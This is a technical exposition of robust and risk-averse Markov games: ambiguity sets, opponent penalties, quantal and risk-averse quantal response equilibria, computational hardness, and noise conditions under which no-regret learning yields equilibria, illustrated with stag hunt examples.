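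In a game, time consistency means that no player wants to abandon the equilibrium policy partway through, provided the others keep to theirs. Mazumdar and colleagues define equilibrium by checking only changes in a single round. For players without bounded rationality, this also rules out gains from changes in several rounds. In the last round, no alternative strategy gives player i a higher value in any state. By monotonicity, using an alternative strategy there cannot raise the table entries in the round before. Changing the strategy in that earlier round brings no gain either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round back to the first.

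For players with bounded rationality, the argument depends on which rounds of their objective include the randomness term −ε_i ν_i(π_i). Mazumdar and colleagues' definition includes it only in the round under consideration, so a player looking ahead counts later noisy play as a pure loss and may gain by planning to play less noisily. The argument works as before if the term is carried back into earlier rounds, as in Mazumdar and colleagues' algorithm, or included in every round, as in Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 definition.

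Shapiro and Li also warn that a nested measure may allow an inconsistent plan if it is not strictly monotone, that is, if its value can stay the same when some outcomes improve. Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 0 on tails and a choice between 5 and 6 on heads. The average over the worst half of outcomes is 0 whatever the player plans for heads, so a plan to take 5 is optimal at the start but not after heads. The backward calculation avoids this by choosing the best action in every state. The problem does not arise under a KL penalty, because the adversary never reduces a positive probability to zero.

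## How robust games differ from robust single-agent decision processes

When everyone else's policies stay fixed, a player in a robust Markov game faces a robust decision process. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, construct this process for games with ambiguity sets. It has the same states, but only the player's own actions. The reward for an action is its average over the other players' mixed strategies, and the set of possible transitions is

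𝒫_i(s, a_i) = { Σ_a_-i π_-i(a_-i | s) P̃(· | s, a_i, a_-i) }

where the adversary picks each P̃(· | s, a_i, a_-i) from the ambiguity set for that joint action. For example, suppose a joint stag hunt leads to a good state with a probability between 0.6 and 1, and a lone stag hunt never does. If the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, hunting stag leads to the good state with a probability between 0.48 and 0.8.

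The new sets are still rectangular because the adversary chooses separately for each state and each of the player's actions, so the robust Bellman equation still holds. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) points out that some Markov policy is also still a best response, even among policies that use the whole history.

Penalties on opponents' strategies can also be classified by rectangularity. Action-dependent risk aversion corresponds to one ambiguity set per state and action, and aggregate risk aversion corresponds to the weaker form, with one set per state.

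### Treating opponents as part of the environment

Mazumdar and colleagues note that their risk-averse games reduce to single-agent risk-sensitive problems if one treats the other players as part of an unknown environment. This reduction works for evaluating one player's options when the others' policies are given, but it fails when all players choose their policies at the same time.

The reference in a robust decision process is fixed, but in a game it changes with the other players' strategies. Suppose two hunters in the one-day stag hunt have each seen the other hunt stag on 60% of past days, and each treats this frequency as a fixed property of the environment. With a KL penalty, action-dependent risk aversion and τ = 0.5, both choose hare, so the actual probability that the other hunts stag is 0. With τ = 0.1, both choose stag, so it is 1. Each hunter has solved a robust decision process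 correctly, but their choices make the 0.6 estimate wrong in both cases.

If the hunters update their estimates and solve again, their strategies settle, because hare is the best reply to hare and stag is the best reply to stag. In some other games, the strategies never settle. Suppose two players each choose action 1 or action 2, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit if they match. After both choose action 1, player 2 switches to action 2. Player 1 follows, player 2 switches back, and the cycle continues. A KL penalty does not stop the cycle, because it has no effect when the reference is a pure strategy. In equilibrium, the references and the strategies agree, which in this game happens when both players choose each action with probability one half.

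### A separate adversary for each player

Suppose a zero-sum game moves to one of two final states with nominal probability 0.5 each. The first gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −1, and the second reverses them. Both players allow for an error of up to 0.1 in the probability. Player 1's adversary lowers the probability of the first state to 0.4, which gives player 1 a value of −0.2. Player 2's adversary raises it to 0.6, so player 2's value is also −0.2. No single model can produce both values, because the players' expected payoffs sum to zero in every model.

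*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the adversary as an implicit player called nature, who may use a different policy against each agent. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) counts one adversary per agent, so a game with n agents has 2n participants. A single model can be the worst case for every player if they share the same rewards and ambiguity set, but usually the adversaries have different objectives.

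Roch and Wang show how this breaks a standard argument for zero-sum games. By Shapley's theorem, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. With ambiguity, player 1 computes the first number and player 2 the second, each under the model worst for that player. In the example, the two numbers are −0.2 and 0.2, so a proof that a robust equilibrium exists cannot start from their equality.

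### Several equilibria instead of one optimal value

The robust Bellman equation for a discounted decision process has one solution, so all optimal policies have the same worst-case value. Robust equilibria of a game can have different values, and robustness does not determine which equilibrium the players should expect. In the one-day stag hunt, suppose each hunter's reward from a joint stag hunt can lie anywhere between 3 and 5. Both hunters plan for the worst case, 3. Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, worth 3 to each, and so is hunting hare, worth 2 to each. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of hunting stag rises from one half to two thirds.

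Robustness can add equilibria to a game. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) gives an example in which the nominal game has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, but the robust game has several equilibria when uncertainty is large. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, only one of them remains, and it converges to the nominal game's Nash equilibrium.

*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* also shows that, in general, a robust equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the nominal game. Suppose that guarding against the wrong model lowers the value of any strategy by between 0 and c. If a player deviates from a robust equilibrium, the nominal payoff of the new strategy is at most its robust value plus c. That robust value is no higher than the equilibrium strategy's robust value, which is no higher than the equilibrium strategy's nominal payoff. The player therefore gains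 at most c in the nominal game. In the stag hunt with the uncertain reward, c is 1, and a hunter who switched to stag at the mixed equilibrium would gain only 0.22 under the nominal rewards.

### How zero-sum structure disappears

An opponent penalty can break zero-sum structure even if everyone knows the payoffs exactly. Mazumdar and colleagues demonstrate this with the matching game, whose payoff table for player 1 is the identity matrix. Both players have aggregate risk aversion with KL penalties. Let τ_1 = 10 and τ_2 = 1, and let player 2 choose action 1 with probability 0.3. If player 1 chooses action 1 with probability x, player 1's payoff is x when player 2 chooses action 1 and 1 − x otherwise. By the entropic formula, the risk-adjusted values are

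V_1 = −(1/10) log( 0.3 · exp(−10x) + 0.7 · exp(−10(1 − x)) )

V_2 = −log( x · exp(0.3) + (1 − x) · exp(0.7) ).

The table shows what happens when player 1 raises x from 0.2 to 0.4.

| | x = 0.2 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's expected payoff | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Player 2's expected payoff | −0.62 | −0.54 |
| Player 1's risk-adjusted value | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Player 2's risk-adjusted value | −0.63 | −0.56 |

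Player 1's expected payoff falls by exactly as much as player 2's rises, but both risk-adjusted values rise. Expressed as losses, player 1's falls from about −0.32 to −0.49 and player 2's from 0.63 to 0.56. Player 2 gains because the actions match less often. Player 1 gains because the lower of the two possible payoffs rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which matters a great deal to a player so cautious that, at x = 0.2, its adversary raises the probability that player 2 chooses action 1 from 0.3 to 0.99. Since one player's gain is no longer always the other's loss, the game is no longer strictly competitive. Mazumdar and colleagues show that the same can happen for every positive τ_2.

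The equilibrium does not change in this example. If both players mix evenly, player 1 receives 0.5 on average whatever player 2 does, so the adversary cannot lower that average. More generally, with aggregate risk aversion, every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum matrix game remains an equilibrium under opponent penalties. Let v be player 1's payoff at the Nash equilibrium. Player 1's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v against any distribution over player 2's actions, so its risk-adjusted value is also v. Any other strategy has a risk-adjusted value no higher than its expected payoff, which is at most v. The same reasoning applies to player 2. With action-dependent risk aversion, a mixed strategy no longer protects the player, so the argument fails and the equilibrium can change.

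Doubt about the environment changes a zero-sum game more than doubt about opponents does. In the example with two final states, the players' robust values sum to −0.4 even though neither player has a choice to make. In a longer game, these values would enter the payoff tables of earlier rounds, so those tables would no longer be zero-sum. An opponent penalty alone does not have this effect if the players follow a Nash equilibrium in every round, because their values then still sum to zero.

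### Environment-robust Markov games

Most work on robust Markov games considers uncertainty about the environment and takes the opponents' strategies as given. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, study discounted games with any number of players, none of whom knows the true data of the game. Each player optimises against a set of possible data without assigning probabilities to them. Kardeş and colleagues prove that equilibria exist and give a mathematical program for computing them.

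Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied this model to multi-agent reinforcement learning, partly because policies trained in simulation had performed poorly in autonomous car racing. They prove that a stationary robust equilibrium exists if the sets of possible rewards and transitions are compact. Another motivation was that an agent may not know the other agents' rewards, but in their definition each agent's adversary changes only that agent's own reward and the transitions. The definition therefore does not protect an agent who misjudges what the others want and so mispredicts what they will do.

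Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues use a finite horizon and give each player a separate ambiguity set for every state and joint action:

𝒰_i(s, a) = { P̃ : D(P̃, P(· | s, a)) ≤ σ_i }

The radius σ_i can differ between players. Let V_i^σ(s; π) be player i's lowest expected total reward over all transition models in these sets. Robust Nash and coarse correlated equilibria follow the ordinary definitions, with V_i^σ in place of V_i.

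A robust correlated equilibrium is also a joint distribution over play, from which no player gains by deviating even after seeing their own recommended action. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same three definitions with φ-divergence sets.

Each adversary acts after the joint action, so it changes the entries of the payoff tables but not how players average over them. A robust Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore an ordinary equilibrium of the same kind for the modified tables in each round. All three kinds exist because each table has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Linear programming can find the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

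Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate the benefit of robustness with a game between a fisherman and officers who try to prevent illegal fishing. The game's state is the number of punishments the fisherman has received, and the fisherman loses the licence at 100. They compute ordinary Nash equilibria for two cities, one with a model parameter of 0.049 and the other with 0.051. The fisherman loses the licence under one equilibrium and receives no punishment under the other. The robust equilibrium gives nearly the same outcome in both cities. This is one constructed example, and robust equilibria can also change abruptly, as when the worst-case value of a joint stag hunt drops below 2.

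Roch and Wang study players who care about their long-run average reward per round. Without discounting, the Bellman rule is no longer a contraction. The adversary may also respond to a tiny change in policy by steering play permanently into a different group of states, which makes the long-run average jump. Roch and Wang construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium exists if every state remains reachable from every other under all policies and all models in a compact and convex set. Under this condition, each player's best responses form a convex set that varies with the others' policies in the way Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires.

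None of these models protects a player against an opponent who departs from the equilibrium. The one-day stag hunt with known rewards has no transitions to distort, so a player with any σ_i behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues contrast their aim with that of earlier work on opponents whose policies change between training and testing.

### Ambiguity sets that depend on the other players

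Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bring the opponents' behaviour into the ambiguity set. They first average the nominal transitions over the other players' strategies,

P^π(· | s, a_i) = Σ_a_-i π_-i(a_-i | s) P(· | s, a_i, a_-i),

and then draw one ball of radius σ_i around this average. For a correlated joint policy, they condition the others' strategies on a_i. The centre of the ball moves whenever the other players change their policies. Shi, Gai and colleagues call these "fictitious" uncertainty sets and use Kakutani's theorem to prove that robust Nash equilibria exist. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends the approach to large state spaces.

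Suppose a partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, and a joint hunt leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one worth 0. A lone stag hunt always leads to the state worth 0. Hunting stag then reaches the good state with nominal probability 0.64. With a single total variation ball of radius 0.2, the adversary can lower this probability to 0.44, so stag is worth 2.2. With a separate set of the same radius for each joint action, the adversary can lower only the success rate of a joint hunt, to 0.6, so stag is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 5 = 2.4. The single ball gives the lower value because the adversary can apply the whole radius to joint hunts, whereas separate sets reserve part of it for lone hunts, which already fail.

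A drop from 0.64 to 0.44 could mean that the partner hunts stag only 55% of the time or that joint hunts succeed only 55% of the time. The ball covers both errors, but one radius has to express the player's caution about both, whereas the two penalties have separate parameters. The two approaches also differ in other ways:

| | Set for each joint action | Ball around the averaged transition | Opponent and environment penalties |
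|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary distorts | Transitions | Transitions after averaging over opponents | Opponents' strategies and transitions |
| Caution parameters per player | σ_i | σ_i | τ_i and β_i |
| Protects immediate rewards against changes in opponents' play | No | No | Yes |
| Protects against actions the opponents never use | No | Yes, through transitions, with total variation | Depends on the opponent penalty; not with KL |

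The averaged ball does not protect immediate rewards, which is a serious limitation. The adversary can change the probabilities of the next state, but the reward for the current round remains an average over the opponents' nominal strategies. In the one-day stag hunt, where the partner's choice affects only the immediate reward, the ball gives no protection. Splitting each next state by reward, as Iyengar does, would fix this. A total-variation ball may also include next states that no action of the opponents could bring about, while an opponent penalty covers only the consequences of their possible actions.

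Shi, Gai and colleagues defend their set with evidence from behavioural economics. In the experiments they cite, people seem to apply a risk measure to the uncertainty other players create, instead of assessing the risk of each joint action and averaging the results. This supports including the opponents' randomness inside the risk measure, but an opponent penalty also does that, so the evidence does not favour a single ball over two penalties. The ball has a separate advantage in learning, because the number of samples needed can grow with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product.

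Robustness also changes the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the radius is 0.2 and hunting stag leads to a state worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If the partner hunts stag with probability one half, stag is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If a public coin decides whether the partner hunts stag or hare, stag is worth 3.2 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 1.6. Without robustness, the value would be 2 either way. Shi, Gai and colleagues therefore define the equilibrium as a distribution over profiles of independent policies, and average the players' robust values over that distribution.

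### Reward ambiguity as regularisation

McMahan and colleagues show that a game with uncertain rewards is equivalent to one with known rewards and an extra term in each player's objective. Let R_i be player i's nominal payoff table and let ℛ_i be a set of possible error tables. In a one-shot game, the robust value is

inf over E in ℛ_i of π_iᵀ(R_i + E)π_-i = π_iᵀR_iπ_-i − Ω_i(π)

where Ω_i(π) = sup over E in ℛ_i of −π_iᵀEπ_-i. The term Ω_i is a regulariser, which depends on the strategies and makes some kinds of play more attractive than others. Since the two objectives are identical, the robust game and the regularised game have the same equilibria. In a finite-horizon Markov game, the same argument works for each state and round, starting from the last.

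For example, suppose all four payoffs in the stag hunt are uncertain, and ℛ_i contains every error table that stretches no vector by more than a factor of α. Then Ω_i = α‖π_i‖‖π_-i‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A pure strategy has length 1 and an even mixture of two actions has length 0.71, so this kind of uncertainty favours mixing. With α = 1 and a partner who hunts stag 60% of the time, pure stag is worth 1.68, while hunting stag 71% of the time is worth 1.73.

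McMahan and colleagues also argue the converse, that common regularisers correspond to robust games. The corresponding ambiguity set is easy to interpret for norms like the one above, but for the entropy regulariser τ_i Σ_a π_i(a) log π_i(a), with weight τ_i, the set depends on the player's own policy. They give the lowest reward in this set as the nominal reward plus τ_i log π_i(a). The sign appears to be wrong, because this term would penalise randomness, whereas subtracting the regulariser encourages it. With the sign corrected, even the lowest reward in the set is above the nominal one for any action that the player does not choose with certainty. The set then excludes the nominal game, so in this case the equivalence is weak evidence that regularised policies are robust.

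Transition uncertainty also leads to a regularised game, but the penalty depends on the values of the next states. For a ball of radius β around the nominal transitions, McMahan and colleagues obtain a penalty of the form β‖V‖‖π‖. The distorted entries in this ball need not be probabilities that sum to one, so adding the same constant to the value of every next state changes the penalty. It would not change if the adversary had to choose among probability distributions.

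### Why robust equilibria are hard to compute

A robust decision process with rectangular uncertainty sets is usually only somewhat harder to solve than an ordinary one, but a robust game can be much harder than its ordinary counterpart. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a two-player zero-sum game with one state, one round and a separate uncertainty interval for each reward. Without this uncertainty, linear programming solves such games efficiently.

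The proof encodes an arbitrary game in the worst-case rewards that the players plan for. For example, subtracting 4 from every payoff in the one-day stag hunt leaves its equilibria unchanged and makes every payoff at most 0. In the nominal game, every payoff is 0, so the game is zero-sum. For each joint action, each player's uncertain reward ranges from that player's reduced stag-hunt payoff up to 0. If both hunt hare, for instance, each player's reward lies between −2 and 0. Both players plan for the lower ends of their intervals, so the robust game is equivalent to the stag hunt and has the same three equilibria.

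The same construction works for any two-player game once we subtract a large enough constant from the payoffs. A fast method for zero-sum robust games would therefore also solve every two-player game quickly, and solving two-player games is PPAD-hard. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that small random changes to the payoffs do not make this problem easy, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

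Uncertain transitions cause the same difficulty in a game with two states and two rounds. Suppose one final state is good for player 1 and equally bad for player 2, and the other is the reverse. For each joint action, player 1 plans for the lowest probability of reaching the first state, and player 2 plans for the highest. These two probabilities can vary almost independently across joint actions, so they can encode the payoffs of two players whose interests are not opposed.

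McMahan and colleagues find an efficient method for zero-sum games with uncertain rewards whose regularisers separate into a part for each player:

Ω_i(π) = Ω_i,own(π_i) + Ω_i,other(π_-i)

Player i cannot influence the second part, so it has no effect on the player's choice and we can drop it. What remains is a zero-sum game in which player 1 maximises, and player 2 minimises,

π_1ᵀR_1π_2 − Ω_1,own(π_1) + Ω_2,own(π_2).

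If the regularisers are strongly convex and easy to compute, this game can be solved in polynomial time, and a Markov game can be solved one round at a time. The condition holds, for instance, if for each opposing action the errors in a player's payoffs form a vector of length at most α, because the worst case then subtracts α‖π_i‖ whatever the opponent does. In the stag-hunt construction, the deduction for each joint action is multiplied by both players' probabilities, so it does not separate.

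In a zero-sum game, doubt about the environment creates this hardness, but under aggregate risk aversion, doubt about the opponent's mixed strategy does not, because the ordinary Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium and linear programming can find it. Ambiguity sets are a special case of convex penalties, so no efficient method can cover all environment penalties without a further condition, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore add bounded rationality to the players' objectives rather than relying on risk aversion alone.

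## Bounded rationality and equilibria that can be computed

Outside zero-sum games, opponent penalties alone do not make equilibria easy to compute. Suppose we multiply every payoff in a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 by a small number c, and give both players a KL penalty with a fixed τ. A strategy's risk-adjusted value is then at most τc²/8 below its expected payoff. At a risk-averse Nash equilibrium, a player could therefore raise their expected payoff by at most τc²/8 by switching strategies, or τc/8 in the units of the original game. For τ = 1 and c = 0.08, that is 1% of the payoff range. A fast method for finding risk-averse Nash equilibria would therefore find approximate Nash equilibria of every two-player game, a problem that is PPAD-hard if the permitted error is small enough.

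### Quantal responses

A quantal response is a rule for choosing a mixed strategy that varies continuously with the actions' payoffs and always gives a better action a higher probability. A perfect maximiser's rule is not a quantal response, because the choice jumps when one action's payoff overtakes another's. Mazumdar and colleagues produce quantal responses by subtracting ε_i ν_i(π_i) from player i's payoff, where ν_i is a strictly convex function and ε_i is the bounded rationality parameter.

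Suppose action a has payoff u(a) and ν is the negative entropy, Σ_a π(a) log π(a). The player maximises

Σ_a π(a) u(a) − ε Σ_a π(a) log π(a).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so u(a) − ε log π(a) is the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the logit rule:

π(a) = exp(u(a)/ε) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/ε)

This is the exponential tilt from the KL penalty with the sign reversed. The adversary tilts the reference distribution towards bad outcomes, and the player tilts a uniform distribution towards good ones.

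Another common choice is the log-barrier, ν(π) = −Σ_a log π(a). It makes u(a) + ε/π(a) equal for every action, so π(a) = ε/(μ − u(a)), where the constant μ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the one-day stag hunt with a partner who hunts stag 60% of the time, stag is worth 2.4 and hare 2. With ε = 0.1, a risk-neutral hunter chooses stag with probability 0.98 under the logit rule and 0.81 under the log-barrier. With ε = 1, they fall to 0.60 and 0.55. The two rules differ most for very bad actions. If one of two actions is worse by 10 and ε = 1, a player using the logit rule chooses it less than once in 20,000 rounds, but a player using the log-barrier chooses it 9% of the time.

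If all players are risk-neutral and use quantal responses to each other's strategies, they are in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Noise alone does not make these equilibria easy to compute. With the logit rule and ε = 0.5, the stag hunt has three of them, in which both hunters choose stag with probability 0.98, 0.50 or 0.02. Only one remains once ε reaches 1, but multiplying the payoffs by ten raises this threshold to 10. Gonzales and colleagues write that entropy regularisation gives a unique equilibrium in any finite game, which is true only if the noise is large enough relative to the payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues know of no class of QRE that can be computed efficiently in all games, because the noise required depends on the number of actions and the size of the rewards.

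The combination is more promising because a condition on the product ετ can hold for payoffs of any size. Multiplying all payoffs by K has the same effect on behaviour as replacing τ with Kτ and ε with ε/K, which leaves the product unchanged. If K is large, the noise becomes negligible, but the players become extremely cautious and approach their security strategies, which linear programming can find. If K is small, the caution becomes negligible, but the noise makes the players randomise almost uniformly.

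### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

With both features, player i's objective in a matrix game is

W_i(π_i, π_-i) = inf over p of { π_iᵀ R_i p + (1/τ_i) D_i(p, π_-i) } − ε_i ν_i(π_i).

A strategy profile π* is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) if W_i(π*_i, π*_-i) ≥ W_i(π_i, π*_-i) for every player i and every strategy π_i. Subtracting a convex function keeps the objective concave in the player's own strategy, so an RQE exists for the same reason that a risk-averse Nash equilibrium does.

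Suppose both hunters in the stag hunt have a KL penalty, a log-barrier and τ = ε = 1. At the RQE, each hunts stag with probability 0.33. Each hunter's adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0.33 to 0.12, which makes stag worth 0.47. Hare is worth 2, and the log-barrier response to these payoffs is again to hunt stag with probability 0.33. An RQE strategy is therefore a quantal response to the payoffs under the adversary's distribution, not under the opponents' actual strategies.

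### An explicit adversary for each player

The infimum inside W_i makes the game awkward to analyse. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore turn each imagined adversary into a participant with a strategy p_i and a payoff of its own, so that n players become 2n participants. Player i now chooses π_i to maximise

G_i = π_iᵀ R_i p_i + (1/τ_i) D_i(p_i, π_-i) − ε_i ν_i(π_i),

and adversary i chooses p_i to maximise

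A_i = −π_iᵀ R_i p_i − (1/τ_i) D_i(p_i, π_-i) + Σ_j≠i ξ_ij ν_j(π_j).

The last sum does not contain p_i, so it does not affect the adversary's choice. It is included for the proof below, which determines the positive numbers ξ_ij.

Every Nash equilibrium (π*, p*) of the larger game gives an RQE of the original one. Suppose player i switches from π*_i to π_i. Since W_i uses the worst distribution for π_i, its new value is at most G_i at (π_i, p*_i). That is at most G_i at (π*_i, p*_i), because π*_i is a best response to p*_i. G_i at (π*_i, p*_i) equals W_i before the switch, because p*_i is the worst distribution for π*_i. The switch therefore cannot increase W_i.

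Conversely, every RQE gives a Nash equilibrium of the larger game once each adversary plays a suitable best response. G_i is concave in π_i and convex in p_i, so by the minimax theorem there is a pair of strategies where neither player i nor adversary i gains by deviating. If the adversary has only one best response, as with a KL penalty, it must be the one in this pair. With a penalty such as total variation there may be several, and the adversary has to play one that forms such a pair with player i's strategy.

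### Why average play is an equilibrium

No-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria, but in most games the players' average strategies in such an equilibrium do not form an equilibrium. In the ordinary stag hunt, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium for both hunters to choose stag when a public coin comes up heads, which it does three quarters of the time, and hare when it comes up tails. But if each hunter independently chooses stag with probability 0.75, stag is worth 3 and hare 2, so both would rather hunt stag every time.

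The larger game does not have this problem if players are cautious and noisy enough. Mazumdar and colleagues prove this for two players, in which case the larger game has four participants. Let σ be a coarse correlated equilibrium of that game, a joint distribution over the four strategies π_1, π_2, p_1 and p_2. When σ comes from a long run of learning, it puts equal weight on the joint strategies played in each round. A hat denotes an average under σ. With only two players, we write ξ_1 for ξ_12 and ξ_2 for ξ_21.

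**Cancel the coupling terms.** The payoff table and the penalty appear in G_1 and A_1 with opposite signs, so

G_1 + A_1 = ξ_1 ν_2(π_2) − ε_1 ν_1(π_1)

G_2 + A_2 = ξ_2 ν_1(π_1) − ε_2 ν_2(π_2).

Multiply the first line by ξ_2 and the second by ε_1, then add them. The terms in ν_1 cancel as well, and the weighted sum of all four payoffs is

S = −(ε_1ε_2 − ξ_1ξ_2) ν_2(π_2).

By the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, player 1's expected payoff under σ is at least what player 1 would get by switching to any fixed strategy π′_1. If the penalty is jointly convex, then for a fixed π′_1, G_1 is jointly convex in p_1 and π_2, so by Jensen's inequality its average under σ is at least its value at the averages p̂_1 and π̂_2. Player 1 therefore gets at least as much under σ as by playing π′_1 against those averages.

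The same argument works for adversary 1 if A_1 is convex in the players' strategies. It is linear in π_1, so the only requirement is that

ξ_1 ν_2(π_2) − (1/τ_1) D_1(p_1, π_2)

be convex in π_2 for every p_1. The number ξ_1 is the smallest one that achieves this. Since player 2 and adversary 2 are in the same position, all four participants get at least as much under σ as they would if everyone played the averages.

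It follows that S at the averages is no higher than the expected value of S under σ. Now suppose ε_1ε_2 ≥ ξ_1ξ_2. Since ν_2 is convex, Jensen's inequality gives the reverse inequality, so the two values are equal. Because S is a weighted sum with positive weights, this requires every term to be equal too, so each participant gets the same at the averages as under σ. That is at least what any deviation would earn against the averages, so the averages are a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. Hence (π̂_1, π̂_2) is an RQE.

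Game theorists call this equilibrium collapse, and it is familiar from two-player zero-sum games. Here it holds for any original payoffs, because they cancel in the first step of the argument.

Mazumdar and colleagues state the result for exact coarse correlated equilibria, but learning stops after finitely many rounds and may only reach an approximate one. The proof also works in that case. For two players with the same parameters, if no participant could have gained more than δ per round by playing a fixed strategy, their average strategies form an 8δ-approximate RQE. The participants can use standard methods such as gradient play or mirror descent. A player needs to know their own payoff table and the other player's current mixed strategy, but not the other player's payoffs. With the log-barrier, slopes grow without limit as a probability approaches zero, so Zhang and Mazumdar suggest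 keeping every probability above a small floor.

### How much noise is enough

The required noise depends on ξ_1 and ξ_2, and therefore on how well the regulariser matches the penalty. For KL with a log-barrier, the expression that must be convex is

Σ_b ( p_1(b)/τ_1 − ξ_1 ) log π_2(b) + a term without π_2.

The logarithm is concave, so none of the brackets may be positive. Since p_1(b) can be as large as 1, the smallest suitable ξ_1 is 1/τ_1. For reverse KL with negative entropy, the expression is (ξ_1 − 1/τ_1) Σ_b π_2(b) log π_2(b) plus a linear term, so ξ_1 is again 1/τ_1. For both pairs, the condition ε_1ε_2 ≥ ξ_1ξ_2 becomes

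ε_1τ_1ε_2τ_2 ≥ 1,

whatever the payoffs.

The penalties and regularisers cannot be paired freely. With KL and negative entropy, no value of ξ_1 works, because the penalty curves too sharply as π_2(b) approaches zero. Total variation is jointly convex, but it has a kink at p = π_2 that no smooth regulariser can remove, so the proof does not cover it as an opponent penalty with either regulariser.

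If both players have the same parameters, the condition is ετ ≥ 1, so halving their caution doubles the minimum noise required. The table illustrates this for the stag hunt with KL and a log-barrier. The last column gives each hunter's average payoff in the original game.

| τ | Smallest ε allowed | Probability of stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.89 |
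| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.85 |

At τ = 0.2, the hunters are almost tossing a coin. At τ = 5, they play fairly deliberately, but mostly hunt hare.

A larger ε_iτ_i for one player can make up for a smaller one for the other. If τ_1 = 10 and ε_1 = 0.5, then ε_1τ_1 is 5, and the other player needs only ε_2τ_2 ≥ 0.2. But if one player is risk-neutral or perfectly rational, the product is zero, and no amount of noise or caution from the other is enough.

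The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) weaken it to 16ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 > 1 for the same two pairs, using a different argument that also shows the equilibrium is unique. Players with the same ε and τ then need only ετ > 1/4. With τ = 1 and ε just above 0.25, the hunters choose stag 13% of the time.

Action-dependent risk aversion requires more noise because the penalties in A_i are multiplied by the probabilities in π_i, so A_i must be made jointly convex in both players' strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues give a general condition but leave specific cases to the reader. For two equal players with KL and a log-barrier, a direct calculation shows that ετ ≥ 3 is enough. Learning is simpler, however, because the worst distribution for each action does not depend on the player's own mixed strategy. The players can learn directly on their risk-adjusted objectives without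 simulating adversaries that learn alongside them.

### More than two players

For n players, Mazumdar and colleagues require

ε_i ≥ Σ_j≠i ξ_ji for every player i.

Either of the two pairs would give ξ_ji = 1/τ_j, so a player's noise must be at least the sum of 1/τ_j over the other players. If everyone has the same parameters, this means ετ ≥ n − 1. At τ = 1, three players need ε = 2 and ten players need ε = 9. The proof sums all 2n payoffs with equal weights, so players can no longer compensate for each other as freely. Even for n = 2, the proof requires both ε_1τ_2 ≥ 1 and ε_2τ_1 ≥ 1, which is stricter than the condition on the product.

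The proof has a more serious problem with three or more players. It needs G_i to be jointly convex in the adversary's choice and the opponents' strategies, which depends on what the adversary is allowed to choose. The 2024 preprint gives the adversary's strategy one entry for each action of each opponent, which suggests a separate mixed strategy for every opponent. The main text of the 2025 conference version gives it one entry for each combination of actions, so it is a joint distribution. A different step of the proof fails in each case.

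When the adversary chooses a joint distribution over the other players' actions, a penalty can be jointly convex in the two distributions it compares, as KL is, and still fail to be jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the players' separate strategies, because an average of product distributions is usually not a product. Suppose a hunter has two partners, who both choose stag for certain on odd days and hare for certain on even days. If the adversary copies them, the penalty is zero every day. On average, each partner hunts stag half the time, and independent partners with these average strategies would make the same choice only half the time. The adversary's average distribution has them always making the same choice. The KL divergence between the two is log 2, or about 0.69, but joint convexity would require it to be no higher than the average penalty, which is zero. The same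 example works for every penalty that is zero only when the two distributions agree.

If the adversary instead chooses a separate strategy for each partner, the sum of one KL penalty per partner is jointly convex, but the expected payoff is no longer linear in the adversary's choice. For example, if a hunt succeeds only when both partners come, the expected payoff contains the product of their probabilities of coming. This product is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but ¼ at their midpoint (½, ½), so the expected payoff is not convex.

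Both difficulties disappear in polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from each opponent. The expected payoff is then linear in the opponents' separate strategies, and the proof works as written. For other games, the n-player theorem may be true, but it needs a different proof. Zhang and Mazumdar call the extension of their own two-player results "straightforward" but do not give it. Their approach does extend for KL with a log-barrier, joint-distribution adversaries and equal parameters, where a direct calculation shows that ετ > (n − 1)²/4 is enough. The noise this argument requires therefore grows with the square of the number of players. The threshold is less than n − 1 for three or four players and more for six or more.

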